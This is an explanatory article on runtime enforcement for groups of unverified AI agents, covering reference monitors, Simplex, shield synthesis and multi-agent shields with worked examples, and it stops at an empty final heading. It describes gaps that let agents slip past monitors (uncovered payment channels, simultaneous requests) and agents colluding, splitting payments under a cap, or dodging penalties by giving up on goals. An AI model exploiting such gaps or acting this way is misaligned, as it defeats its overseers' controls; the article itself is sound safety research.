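# Runtime shields, permissions and protocols as guarantees for groups of unverified AI agents

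## What is guaranteed when behaviour is enforced instead of verified?

Runtime enforcement changes or blocks a program's actions while it runs, so that a stated property holds whatever the program attempts. The idea comes from computer security, where shared machines have to run code that nobody has checked. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are systems where a trained model, often a large language model, chooses and carries out actions with little human involvement, such as sending an email, moving money or steering a vehicle. Runtime shields, permission checks, sandboxes and interaction protocols are forms of enforcement. The alternative is verification, which shows before deployment that the agent itself satisfies the property.

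The choice between enforcing and verifying behaviour matters most where many agents act together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observed that developers tested AI systems in isolation even though those systems would soon interact. The agents in a group may come from different companies, change from week to week, or join after the others have started. An operator who cannot verify them may still be able to control which of their actions take effect, such as bank payments, file changes or vehicle movements.

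### The two claims in symbols

Let π stand for an agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its next action from what it has observed so far, and let φ stand for the property. The notation π ⊨ φ means "π satisfies φ". Verification establishes

π ⊨ φ

for one particular π. Enforcement places a component E between the agent and the world. If E[π] is the agent together with that component, the claim becomes

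for every π: E[π] ⊨ φ

and for a group of n agents

for every π₁, …, πₙ: E[π₁, …, πₙ] ⊨ φ.

If a company retrains its agent, someone has to repeat the verification for the new policy π. The enforcement claim already covers the new policy because it holds for every policy, including broken or hostile ones. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) builds this into a definition, calling a gate in front of an agent's tools sound if the actions that get through are safe for every possible stream of proposals.

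The enforcement claim is also weaker because it carries no information about the agent. An agent behind an enforcer may repeatedly attempt a forbidden action that an agent satisfying φ by itself would not take. Soundness also does not guarantee that the system is useful, since a gate that blocks everything is sound for any rule that inaction cannot break. Ray therefore pairs soundness with transparency, which requires the gate to leave a stream of proposals unchanged if the whole stream complies with the rule.

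*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider) points out that a program needs no runtime enforcement if someone can prove that it complies. For language-model agents, such proofs are a long way off. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. Testing cannot replace proof. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, made this point about "tiger teams", the experts whom organisations ask to break into their own computers. Such a team can find flaws, but if it fails to break in, the security of the system is still unknown.

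Both claims depend on the formula φ expressing what people meant. If it does not, an agent can satisfy φ, or an enforcer can impose it, and the harm can still happen. This is a practical problem. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues report, language models translated plain-language requirements into a formal planning language with the right meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases.

### Why safe agents do not make a safe group

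Verifying separately that each agent satisfies φ (π₁ ⊨ φ, π₂ ⊨ φ and so on) does not prove that the group satisfies φ. Each proof rests on assumptions about the agent's surroundings, which include the other agents.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a driving experiment in which they fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. One learned the American convention of moving right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and the other learned an Indian convention of moving left. A vision model described each road scene, and the two language models chose what to do. Base models without this training failed in 2 of 40 simulations, while the fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 because they did not clear a path. The experimenters deliberately chose conflicting conventions, so this result does not estimate how often real fleets would fail. It does show that drivers who each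 follow a good rule can together block an emergency vehicle.

Information can combine in the same way. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) note in *Institutional AI* that several agents may each disclose something harmless and together allow an inference that the rules prohibit. For example, one agent might give out a customer's postcode and another the same customer's date of birth.

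Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share an objective, as with the two drivers. Conflict is failure among agents whose objectives differ but are not wholly opposed. They reach one outcome when another available outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. The standard example is exhausting a shared resource. In GovSim, a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues, language models share a lake, a pasture or a pollution limit, and even the most advanced models prevented collapse only 54% of the time. Collusion is cooperation that other people do not want, such as when pricing programs settle on high prices at customers' expense.

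An enforcer can work the same way against miscoordination, conflict and collusion, provided that somebody can describe the harmful event in advance. This is possible for a collision but often not for a collusive price, since an honest seller might charge the same price, and the collusion lies in the pattern or the reason behind it. With miscoordination and conflict, the loss may also be a missed benefit, which blocking actions will not provide.

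### A worked example: five payments of 3,000

Suppose a company lets five purchasing agents pay its suppliers, under the rule that no supplier may receive more than 10,000 a day. The company puts a check with a limit of 10,000 in each agent's payment tool. On Monday each agent sends 3,000 to the same supplier.

Each check compares 3,000 with the 10,000 limit and allows the payment, so the supplier receives 15,000 from the five agents. No agent has exceeded its own limit, and a proof that each agent "never sends anyone more than 10,000 a day" would have been correct.

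What the per-agent checks lack is a shared memory. Ray analyses almost the same rule, a daily cap on the total that goes to any one recipient, and shows that one counter for each combination of recipient and day is enough to enforce it. Before a payment of v to recipient k on day w, the gate tests whether

spent(k, w) + v ≤ 10,000.

If so, it releases the payment and adds v to the counter. If not, it blocks the payment and leaves the counter alone.

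| Proposed payment | Per-agent check | Total already sent | Total if paid | Group-level check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: 3,000 | allow | 0 | 3,000 | allow |
| Agent 2: 3,000 | allow | 3,000 | 6,000 | allow |
| Agent 3: 3,000 | allow | 6,000 | 9,000 | allow |
| Agent 4: 3,000 | allow | 9,000 | 12,000 | block |
| Agent 5: 3,000 | allow | 9,000 | 12,000 | block |

The counter works without recording who paid or why. Each agent may have thought the same invoice was its own to pay (miscoordination), the agents may have been racing to spend a common budget (conflict), or they may have deliberately split one large payment to stay under the limit (collusion). The numbers and the result are the same in all three cases.

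The counter does have to match each payment to the right recipient, even if the supplier has two bank accounts, and to the right day, for which Ray assumes a trusted clock. If all five payments arrive at once, and five copies of the check read a total of zero before any of them writes a new one, all five payments pass. The gate therefore has to either judge the joint action, meaning the combination of actions that all agents take in one step, or queue the payments and update the counter after each.

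The company could avoid shared memory by cutting each of the five agents' limits to 2,000, which would keep their total within the 10,000 cap. But then no agent could pay an ordinary bill of 3,000, even on a day when the other four are idle, and adding a sixth agent with the same limit would break the guarantee.

### Traces, safety and liveness

Traces are the standard way to state such guarantees exactly. A trace is the sequence of states and actions that a system produces as it runs, and a property is the set of acceptable traces. The purchasing system's trace contains every agent's payments in order, so it shows the violation that no single agent's payments contain.

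Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, distinguished two kinds of property in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put both into formal terms. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if

for every trace σ not in P, there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σ[1..i]β is not in P.

Here σ[1..i] is the first i steps of σ. The formula means that every violation shows up in a finite initial part of the trace, and nothing later can repair it. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls that part a bad prefix. Without the group-level check, the shortest bad prefix on Monday ends with the fourth payment, which takes the total to 12,000. The rule concerns money sent, so a refund an hour later would not undo the violation.

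Enforcing a safety property means stopping the action that would complete a bad prefix. A monitor can do this because the decision depends only on the past and the proposed next step, which is the only information it has.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite trace α has some continuation β for which αβ is in P. "Every approved invoice is eventually paid" is an example. However long an invoice has been waiting, it may still be paid later, so a monitor can never detect a violation and step in. In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop acting.

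Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The company requires its agents never to exceed the cap, which is a safety property, and to pay every approved invoice, which is a liveness property. The counter enforces the cap, but it's up to the agents to pay the two blocked invoices on Tuesday, and this kind of monitoring has no general way to get them paid if the agents stop trying.

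### The reference monitor

The gate with the counter is an example of a reference monitor, a component outside the agent that must approve every security-relevant action before it takes effect. The concept dates from the early 1970s, and Anderson's report set out its requirements. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that one of them might be malicious and could run any program from a legitimate account. The report proposed checking each reference that a program made to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user was entitled to do. Unverified agents pose a similar threat, since in both cases the defender makes no assumption about what the program will try.

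Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every reference, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The requirement that every relevant action pass through the monitor before it takes effect is now known as complete mediation. It is hard to check. Schneider considers a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The rule protects the file only if its author has found every way the program can send a message, including those deep inside the system. The payment cap has the same weakness. If one agent also holds a company credit card, the counter correctly tracks the payments that pass through it, but the supplier can still receive 15,000.

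The size requirement leads to the idea of a trusted base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Anderson argued that any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security system and must meet the same standards. His example was a Honeywell computer of the time, whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. Most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, so it belonged to the trusted base. With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

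Enforcement still requires engineers to verify the monitor, but not the agents. The advantage is that they can keep a monitor small and stable, which is rarely possible with a trained model. For the payment cap, the trusted base includes the counter, the clock, the list that matches accounts to recipients, the gateway to the bank, and whatever keeps the agents from altering any of these. Anderson's concept also assumes that users are who they claim to be, that the hardware works, and that nobody can get at the machine or its communication lines.

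### Three places to put the enforcer

Enforcement can act on an agent's choice of action. This is the usual approach in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and will try dangerous actions unless something prevents it. A shield is computed from a model of the environment and a safety property, and it allows only actions after which safety can still be maintained. This condition matters in physical settings. When a fast car is ten metres from a wall, every action open to it may end in a crash, so the shield has to intervene earlier.

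A second place to enforce behaviour is the agent's access to tools and machines. Language-model agents affect the world mostly through tool calls, such as a request to send an email or run a command, and a permission check can accept or refuse each one. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. Both follow the principle of least privilege, which says that each user or program should have only the access its task requires. Schneider traces this principle to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

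Finally, the rules of interaction between agents can enforce behaviour. An interaction protocol fixes which messages or transactions are valid, and in what order. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues trace this approach to "electronic institutions", research that specifies roles, admissible messages and sanctions separately from the internals of the agents, so that strangers can take part. A rule may make a forbidden act impossible, which researchers call regimentation. For instance, an auction server can reject any bid below the current highest, so a low bid has no effect, whoever sends it. A rule may instead detect the act and penalise it. A penalty changes the consequences of the act but leaves it possible, so any assurance it gives covers only agents that respond to penalties, not every π.

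## How does a shield keep learning agents safe under one supervisor?

Shields grew out of the Simplex architecture, a design from control engineering. Simplex pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. The complex controller runs the machine most of the time, and a switch transfers control to the simple one when a command could lead to danger. Researchers later replaced the hand-built backup with a set of permitted actions that a program computes from a model. They applied this first to single systems and then to groups of agents under one supervisor, which observes every agent's situation and can change any agent's action.

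### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex as a way to upgrade industrial and military software while it runs. In one anecdote, a factory never installed a tested improvement because the last change to its control code had halted production. The standard protection at the time was to run identical programs on several computers and follow the majority. But identical programs share the same design errors, and voting hinders upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the upgraded ones. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the whole system fails.

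Simplex lets the programs behave differently as long as both meet the same safety requirements. Sha and colleagues sort the machine's states into operational states, mishap states (in which damage or injury occurs), and the hazardous states between them. The safety margin is the distance from the operational states to the nearest mishap state, which gives the switch room to act before a mishap.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can let the fast program rearrange the list but prevent it from adding, deleting or altering items. A checker then reads the result once to confirm the order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would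 be even if a person replaced it.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Simplex instead tests whether the machine would still be stable under the simple controller after the command, and accepts any command that passes. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, and its sophisticated normal controller should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an even simpler backup, the fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre that Auto GCAS uses to keep military aircraft from hitting the ground. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which the switch can also return control to the complex controller once the machine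 is safe and stable.

The guarantee depends on the simple parts. Sha requires that they run on time, that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt them, and that they work correctly despite the faults the designers have assumed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design no longer protects the machine if an operating system failure takes down the safety controller or the switch. The operating system is therefore part of the trusted base. Simplex is still proposed for systems with learned components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as the layer that acts during operation, on the grounds that testing and verification before deployment cannot anticipate everything such a system will meet.

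### From a backup controller to a shield

In a Simplex system, someone has to design the backup and work out when to switch to it. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues automated this work for hardware circuits in *Shield Synthesis* (2015). Their program takes a short list of safety properties and produces a shield that sits behind the circuit and corrects its output.

The main example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have a green light, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. The full controller might also handle pedestrian buttons, timers and traffic forecasts, which can make it too complex to verify. The shield needs only these three rules, and the program produced it in a fraction of a second.

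Schneider's monitors halt a program that is about to break a rule, but this shield can't do that because a traffic light has to show something at every moment. The shield must replace a forbidden output immediately, with no information about what comes next. If the controller turns both lights green, the shield could show red for both roads or for only one, and it has no way to determine which the controller was meant to show. Bloem and colleagues' shield tracks every permitted output that could have been the intended one until later outputs settle which it was.

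A *k*-stabilising shield may depart from the controller's output for at most *k* consecutive steps after a violation. If a second violation occurs within that time, the shield keeps enforcing the rules but stops trying to stay close to the controller's output. Some researchers objected that this approach handles bursts of errors badly. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) compares *k*-stabilising shields with shields that minimise the departure at each step or over a chosen number of steps. All of these shields enforce the critical rules, but they differ in how much of the controller's other behaviour they preserve.

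Bloem and colleagues assumed that violations are rare. A reinforcement learning agent breaks that assumption because it learns by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to keep such agents safe both during and after training.

### How a program computes a shield

The computation starts from an abstract model of the environment, which lists what can happen after each action. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The agent's task is to save energy, but the model omits energy use because the agent can learn about that for itself.

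Next, the program turns the safety property into an automaton, a small machine that reads the trace step by step and enters an error state when it has read a bad prefix. In the tank example, the property requires that the tank neither overflow nor run dry and, to limit wear, that the valve keep each setting for at least three seconds. The automaton must therefore track how recently the valve changed.

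The program combines the model and the automaton into a product game between the agent's side and the environment. Each state of the game consists of a model state and an automaton state. The environment may do anything the model permits, and the agent's side loses if the automaton enters the error state. The game for the water tank has 602 states.

The program then removes losing states. It begins with all states except the error state:

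W₀ = all states that do not yet violate the property.

In each round it keeps only the states that offer a way to remain in the set:

Wᵢ₊₁ = all states in Wᵢ with at least one action after which every possible next state is in Wᵢ.

Removing one state can make another state a losing one, so the program repeats this until nothing changes. It has to stop because the number of states is finite. The states that remain form the winning region W, from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe forever. In each state s of W, the shield permits

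allowed(s) = all actions after which every possible next state is in W.

For the tank, the resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. This is because the valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds, and in that time up to 6 litres could flow in while none flows out.

Solving such a game takes time proportional to its number of states and transitions. Physical positions and speeds are continuous, so a finite game can only approximate them. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses a continuous model of motion instead. Engineers prove that a control rule is safe for this model, and a tool then converts the rule into a check that runs beside the agent.

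### A worked example: braking before a wall

Suppose an agent controls a vehicle that is at distance d from a wall and moves towards it at speed v. In each step, the agent changes v by −1, 0 or +1, and the vehicle then moves forward by the new v. Speed cannot fall below zero, and the vehicle crashes if d reaches zero or less.

A vehicle that brakes as hard as it can from speed v moves v−1, then v−2, and so on down to 1, before it stops. These distances add up to v(v−1)/2, so the winning region is

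d > v(v−1)/2.

The program reaches the same result by removing states. With a top speed of 4, it keeps the following distances after each round.

| Speed v | Start: no crash yet | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d > 0 | d > 0 | d > 0 | d > 0 |
| 2 | d > 0 | d > 1 | d > 1 | d > 1 |
| 3 | d > 0 | d > 2 | d > 3 | d > 3 |
| 4 | d > 0 | d > 3 | d > 5 | d > 6 |

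A fourth round changes nothing. A vehicle at d = 6 with v = 3 is inside the winning region because 6 is greater than 3. The shield checks where each action would lead.

| Action | New speed | New distance | Distance needed | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake (−1) | 2 | 4 | more than 1 | allow |
| Coast (0) | 3 | 3 | more than 3 | block |
| Accelerate (+1) | 4 | 2 | more than 6 | block |

The shield allows only braking, although a check for immediate crashes would also allow coasting and accelerating. After coasting, the vehicle would be at distance 3 from the wall with speed 3. Even if it then braked as hard as possible, it would be at distance 1 after one step and at the wall after two.

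After the vehicle brakes once, it is at d = 4 with v = 2. The shield still lets the agent choose between braking again and coasting, because coasting would leave the vehicle at d = 2 with v = 2.

### Masking an action or correcting it

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the agent chooses an action. A shield placed before the choice masks the unsafe actions, so the agent picks only from safe ones. A shield placed after the choice replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. This second arrangement also works with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield then carries out the first safe one.

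When a shield replaces an unsafe action, designers can penalise the agent for proposing it or credit the proposal with the reward that the replacement earned. If the proposal earns that reward, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions forever, because it has no reason to stop. Even penalties do not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

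Both kinds of shield interfere minimally, blocking an action only if safety cannot be guaranteed after it under the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any blocked action, an environment that fits the model and in which the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did later. A shield that allowed more would therefore be unsafe in at least one environment that the designers had declared possible. How much the shield blocks still depends on the model. If the real inflow to the water tank never exceeded 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe, but a shield whose model allows for 2 litres per second must block it.

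### The guarantee and its premise

The central theorem is that such a shield E makes every policy π safe (E[π] ⊨ φ), provided that the system starts in the winning region and the model contains every transition that can really happen.

Every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action, because the program removes any state without one. Every allowed action keeps the system in the winning region, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model. The system therefore never leaves the region, which contains no violations. This proof holds for every policy because it doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the allowed actions.

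The safety guarantee depends on the premise about the model. Suppose the road is wet and braking sometimes leaves the speed unchanged. At d = 6 and v = 3, the shield still makes the vehicle brake, but the vehicle may end up at d = 3 with v = 3, where even working brakes cannot keep it safe. Alshiekh and colleagues' game counts any event that the model rules out as a win for the agent's side, so the theorem no longer guarantees safety once such an event has occurred.

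They trained agents on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari submarine game *Seaquest* and the water tank. Synthesis took two seconds or less where they report a time. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations of the rules about oxygen and surfacing without changing the score. However, it read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the agent had only the screen image. The grid-world shields also came from exact models. Perfect safety already follows from the theorem when the information is this good, so the experiments are more useful as evidence of how shielding affects learning. Shielding generally improved learning, although in the larger grid world only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best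 route.

### Probabilistic and online shields

If the wet-road shield's model allowed the brakes to fail at any step, the environment in the game could make them fail every time. Every moving vehicle would then be in a losing state, so the shield would keep the vehicle parked.

Probabilistic shields account for how likely each outcome is. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) builds on a method by Jansen and colleagues that calculates, for each action, the lowest probability of a violation that the agent could still achieve afterwards. The shield blocks an action if this probability exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a chosen threshold.

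This guarantee is relative to the safest available action, so the shield allows that action even if it carries a 40% risk. Small risks also add up over time. With a 0.1% chance of collision at each decision, the chance of at least one collision in 1,000 independent decisions is about 63%.

Könighofer and colleagues also compute the shield while the agent is running, rather than all in advance. A robot travelling down a corridor, for example, has nothing to decide until it reaches the end. An online shield uses that time to build a small model of the near future, including where other agents may be by then, and calculates the risk of each option. This makes large environments manageable, but the calculation covers only a fixed number of future steps. The team tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake* and reports that the shields could be computed fast enough during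 play.

The shield in this method controls only one agent. It needs a probabilistic model of how the other agents choose their actions, which the designers may obtain by observing them. The guarantee holds for any policy of the shielded agent, but not for arbitrary behaviour by the others. A hostile agent that changes its habits could make the calculated probabilities wrong, and Könighofer and colleagues exclude truly adversarial behaviour from their method's scope.

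### One shield over joint actions

A supervisor that controls every agent doesn't need to predict what they will choose. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) synthesise one central shield in the same way as for a single agent, except that each action in the game is a joint action of all the agents. The single-agent theorem still holds, so safety is guaranteed for every combination of policies π₁, …, πₙ.

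In one example, a blue robot and an orange robot stand in cells 3 and 4 of a row of six. Each can move left, move right or stay. If blue stays and orange moves left, they collide. Orange could safely move left if blue did too, so the shield has to check both actions together. It replaces the pair (stay, left) with (stay, stay) and gives orange a small penalty. To prevent collisions, the shield's model needs only the distance between the robots and their joint actions, not their destinations.

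For groups, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues add a second condition to minimal interference, that the shield should change the actions of as few agents as possible. In the example, it changes only orange's action. Suppose instead that blue moves right and orange moves left, so they would collide. Telling both to stay would change two actions, while sending both left or both right would change only one, so the condition favours making one robot retreat in front of the other. The condition doesn't determine which robot retreats or consider how much each one loses.

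The game solved to synthesise a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the time needed to solve it grows in proportion to its size. If each robot has 5 possible actions, two robots have 25 joint actions, four have 625 and ten have almost 10 million. Joint states multiply in the same way. If each robot can be in 100 places, two robots have 10,000 combinations of places and four have 100 million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not synthesise a central shield for more than two robots on their grid maps.

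### Factored shields

To get round this limit, they divided the map into blocks and gave each block its own shield. A factored shield monitors the agents currently in its block, and its size depends on how many agents the block can hold, regardless of how many exist elsewhere.

Shields have to coordinate when a robot moves between blocks. Suppose the first shield covers cells 1 to 3 and the second covers cells 4 to 6. To move from cell 4 to cell 3, orange must request permission from the second shield to leave and from the first to join. Without both permissions, it stays where it is. Because orange might remain in cell 4, the second shield keeps other robots out of that cell until orange has gone.

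This works because staying put is a safe default on a grid, which it isn't for a vehicle at speed. The shields also depend on a common procedure to reconcile their decisions, so the group is still under one supervisor. Shields that cannot communicate need a different argument for safety. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues chose the blocks by hand for each problem.

Four of the six benchmarks used to test the shields were grid maps with two robots. The robots learned with CQ-learning, an algorithm that takes other agents into account only where conflicts arise. The table gives the average number of steps the trained robots needed to reach their targets.

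| Map | Shortest possible | No shield | Average collisions without shield | Central shield | Factored shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.66 | 0.40 | 7.03 | 7.31 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 10.96 | 0.20 | 12.08 | 13.20 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.93 | 0.90 | 28.38 | 29.96 |
| SUNY | 10 | 13.97 | 0.30 | 11.97 | 14.02 |

Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions. The central shield also shortened the routes on every map except Pentagon, possibly because removing unsafe actions made learning more stable. Robots were slightly slower with factored shields than with the central shield on all four maps, since they sometimes had to wait at the borders.

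The other two benchmarks had four agents, too many for a central shield. These agents used MADDPG, an algorithm in which each agent learns to predict the policies of the others. In the "cross" task, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in 20,000 training episodes, and in the "antipodal" task they collided more than 14,000 times. Agents with factored shields never collided, but in the antipodal task they earned lower rewards than unshielded agents.

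ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tested whether penalties alone could prevent collisions. They trained robots on the grid maps without a shield and steadily raised the penalty. With independent Q-learning, a simple algorithm in which each agent ignores the others, larger penalties did not guarantee that collisions would stop. On two of the maps, the robots learned to avoid the penalty by giving up on their targets.

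### Dynamic shields

Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove the delays at fixed borders. Each agent starts with its own shield. When agents come close, their shields merge into one that checks their joint actions. When they move apart, the shield splits again. On the grid maps, agents with dynamic shields needed fewer steps to reach their targets than agents with factored shields.

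The amount of computation now depends on how many agents are close together. If the whole group gathers in one place, the shields merge into a single central shield and the computation grows exponentially again. To keep the games small enough to solve during operation, Xiao and colleagues look only k steps ahead and compute a new shield when the old one expires or an agent is about to leave the area the shield covers.

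The limited look-ahead weakens the guarantee. In the earlier example, with the vehicle at d = 6 and v = 3, a shield that looks two steps ahead allows the agent to coast because it can then brake without crashing within those two steps. But when the shield recomputes at d = 3 and v = 3, every sequence of two actions ends in a crash. Looking four steps ahead would be enough in this example because the top speed is 4, but heavier or faster vehicles need more. Xiao and colleagues prove that agents stay safe while each shield lasts, but not that a safe action will always remain when the next shield begins. Guaranteeing that requires a long enough look-ahead or a condition on the final state.

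When the shield had an exact model of how the agents move, there were no collisions in testing in two tasks with continuous movement and up to 12 agents. With 12 agents trained by the MADDPG learning algorithm, replacing the shield with a safety reward led to averages of 38 and 44 collisions. Control barrier functions, a method from control theory that limits how agents may approach the edge of a safe region, also prevented every collision, but with 12 agents they earned somewhat lower rewards than dynamic shielding.

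Xiao and colleagues then let the system learn the model from experience. The safety rate, apparently the share of steps without a collision, stayed above 90% but no longer reached 100%. They acknowledge that errors in a learned model can build up over several predicted steps, which their method does not address.

### Model-predictive shields

Model-predictive shielding uses a backup, as Simplex does. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Li and colleagues in which the shield checks during operation whether the learned policy will keep the system safe, and switches to a safe policy if it won't. The shield doesn't have to compute the whole winning region in advance.

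Relying on one backup plan can save a lot of computation in a group. To check one joint plan for ten robots, the shield has to compare 45 pairs of robots at each step, whereas a central shield would have to consider almost 10 million joint actions in each state. However, a shield that relies on one backup plan is less permissive. Suppose two vehicles approach a crossing and the backup plan is for both to brake. At some point, neither may be able to stop in time, but one could safely accelerate through the crossing before the other arrives. The full winning region includes that situation, but a shield that relies only on the braking plan has to keep the vehicles out of it.

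The backup also has to be safe, which is difficult to prove in advance if it is a learned or otherwise complex controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. It treats both controllers as black boxes and proves that the combined system is safe. In one case study, neural networks steer groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and occasionally issue unsafe commands, but the checks keep the aircraft from colliding.

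## Can each agent have its own shield and the group still be safe?

A supervisor that observes and controls every agent is not always available. Vehicles from different makers may have no common controller, and robots may have to act faster than they can exchange messages. The alternative is a local shield, which restricts one agent using only what that agent can observe. A local shield stays with its agent and needs no permission from other shields, unlike the factored shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, which each cover part of the map.

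If the agents can't communicate, the group is safe only if every combination of actions their separate shields allow is safe. This condition can rule out good joint behaviour, and researchers have mostly worked on ruling out less of that behaviour.

### Two agents and one unsafe pair

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the smallest example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and only the pair (1,1) is unsafe. 1 could mean driving onto a narrow bridge, and 0 waiting. The team gets the highest reward from (1,0), where agent 1 drives and agent 2 waits.

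A central shield blocks the action pair (1,1) and allows the other three. If each agent instead has a local shield that assumes nothing about the other agent, agent 1's shield has to forbid 1, because agent 2 might also play 1. Agent 2's shield has to forbid 1 for the same reason. Both agents must then always wait, so neither ever crosses the bridge.

Agent 2 can solve this by promising always to play 0. Agent 1's shield can then allow both actions, which makes the best pair, (1,0), available again. The pair (1,1) is still impossible as long as agent 2 keeps its promise.

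| Arrangement | Agent 1 may play | Agent 2 may play | Pairs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | depends on agent 2 | depends on agent 1 | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) |
| Local shields without promises | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| Agent 2 promises 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0), (1,0) |
| Agent 1 promises 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | (0,0), (0,1) |

No promise can restore all three safe pairs. If M₁ and M₂ are the sets of actions that the two local shields allow, the group can carry out every pair in the product M₁ × M₂. M₁ must contain 1 to allow (1,0), and M₂ must contain 1 to allow (0,1), so the product also contains the unsafe pair (1,1).

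### Splitting a central shield

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start with a finished central shield and split it into one shield per agent. Adalat and colleagues describe a program that, for each state of the central shield and each observation, picks one joint action known to be safe. The program then tries adding actions to each agent's set, and keeps an addition only if every combination of one action from each set is still safe.

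In the bridge example, the program might start from (0,0). It can add 1 to agent 1's set because (1,0) is safe. It then has to reject 1 for agent 2, since that would allow (1,1). The result is the same as if agent 2 had promised to play 0. If the program had tried agent 2 first, it would have kept (0,1) and lost (1,0), the pair with the highest reward. The program may lose the better pair because it checks only whether adding an action is safe, not how much reward it brings.

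The local shields are sound because together they allow only joint actions that the central shield would also allow. The group therefore never leaves the central shield's winning region, whatever policies the agents follow.

Each local shield must also track the state the central shield would be in. The program therefore rejects an addition if some agent could no longer work out the next shield state from its own observations. Suppose a crossing takes two steps and agent 2 cannot see the bridge. If agent 1 may either drive or wait, agent 2's shield cannot determine whether the bridge will be occupied in the next step, so the program has to allow agent 1 only one of the two actions.

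According to *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024), a later paper by the same three researchers, multi-agent shielding had been limited to settings where all agents observe the same information. Most real tasks do not meet this condition, and the paper extends the approach to agents that observe different things.

Melcer and colleagues report that agents with split shields performed about as well as agents with a central shield in several tasks. In a poster, Melcer (2024) describes experiments on grid worlds, including one where the robots have momentum. The shielded robots never collided in training or evaluation, while the unshielded robots collided thousands of times in training.

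This method needs no supervisor during operation, but it still requires computing a central shield beforehand, which takes exponential work. It also needs a model and a safety property. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, proposes learning the shield when neither is available, for cooperating agents that can observe everything. The proof for computed shields assumes a complete model, so it does not carry over directly to learned shields.

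### Promises in a fixed order

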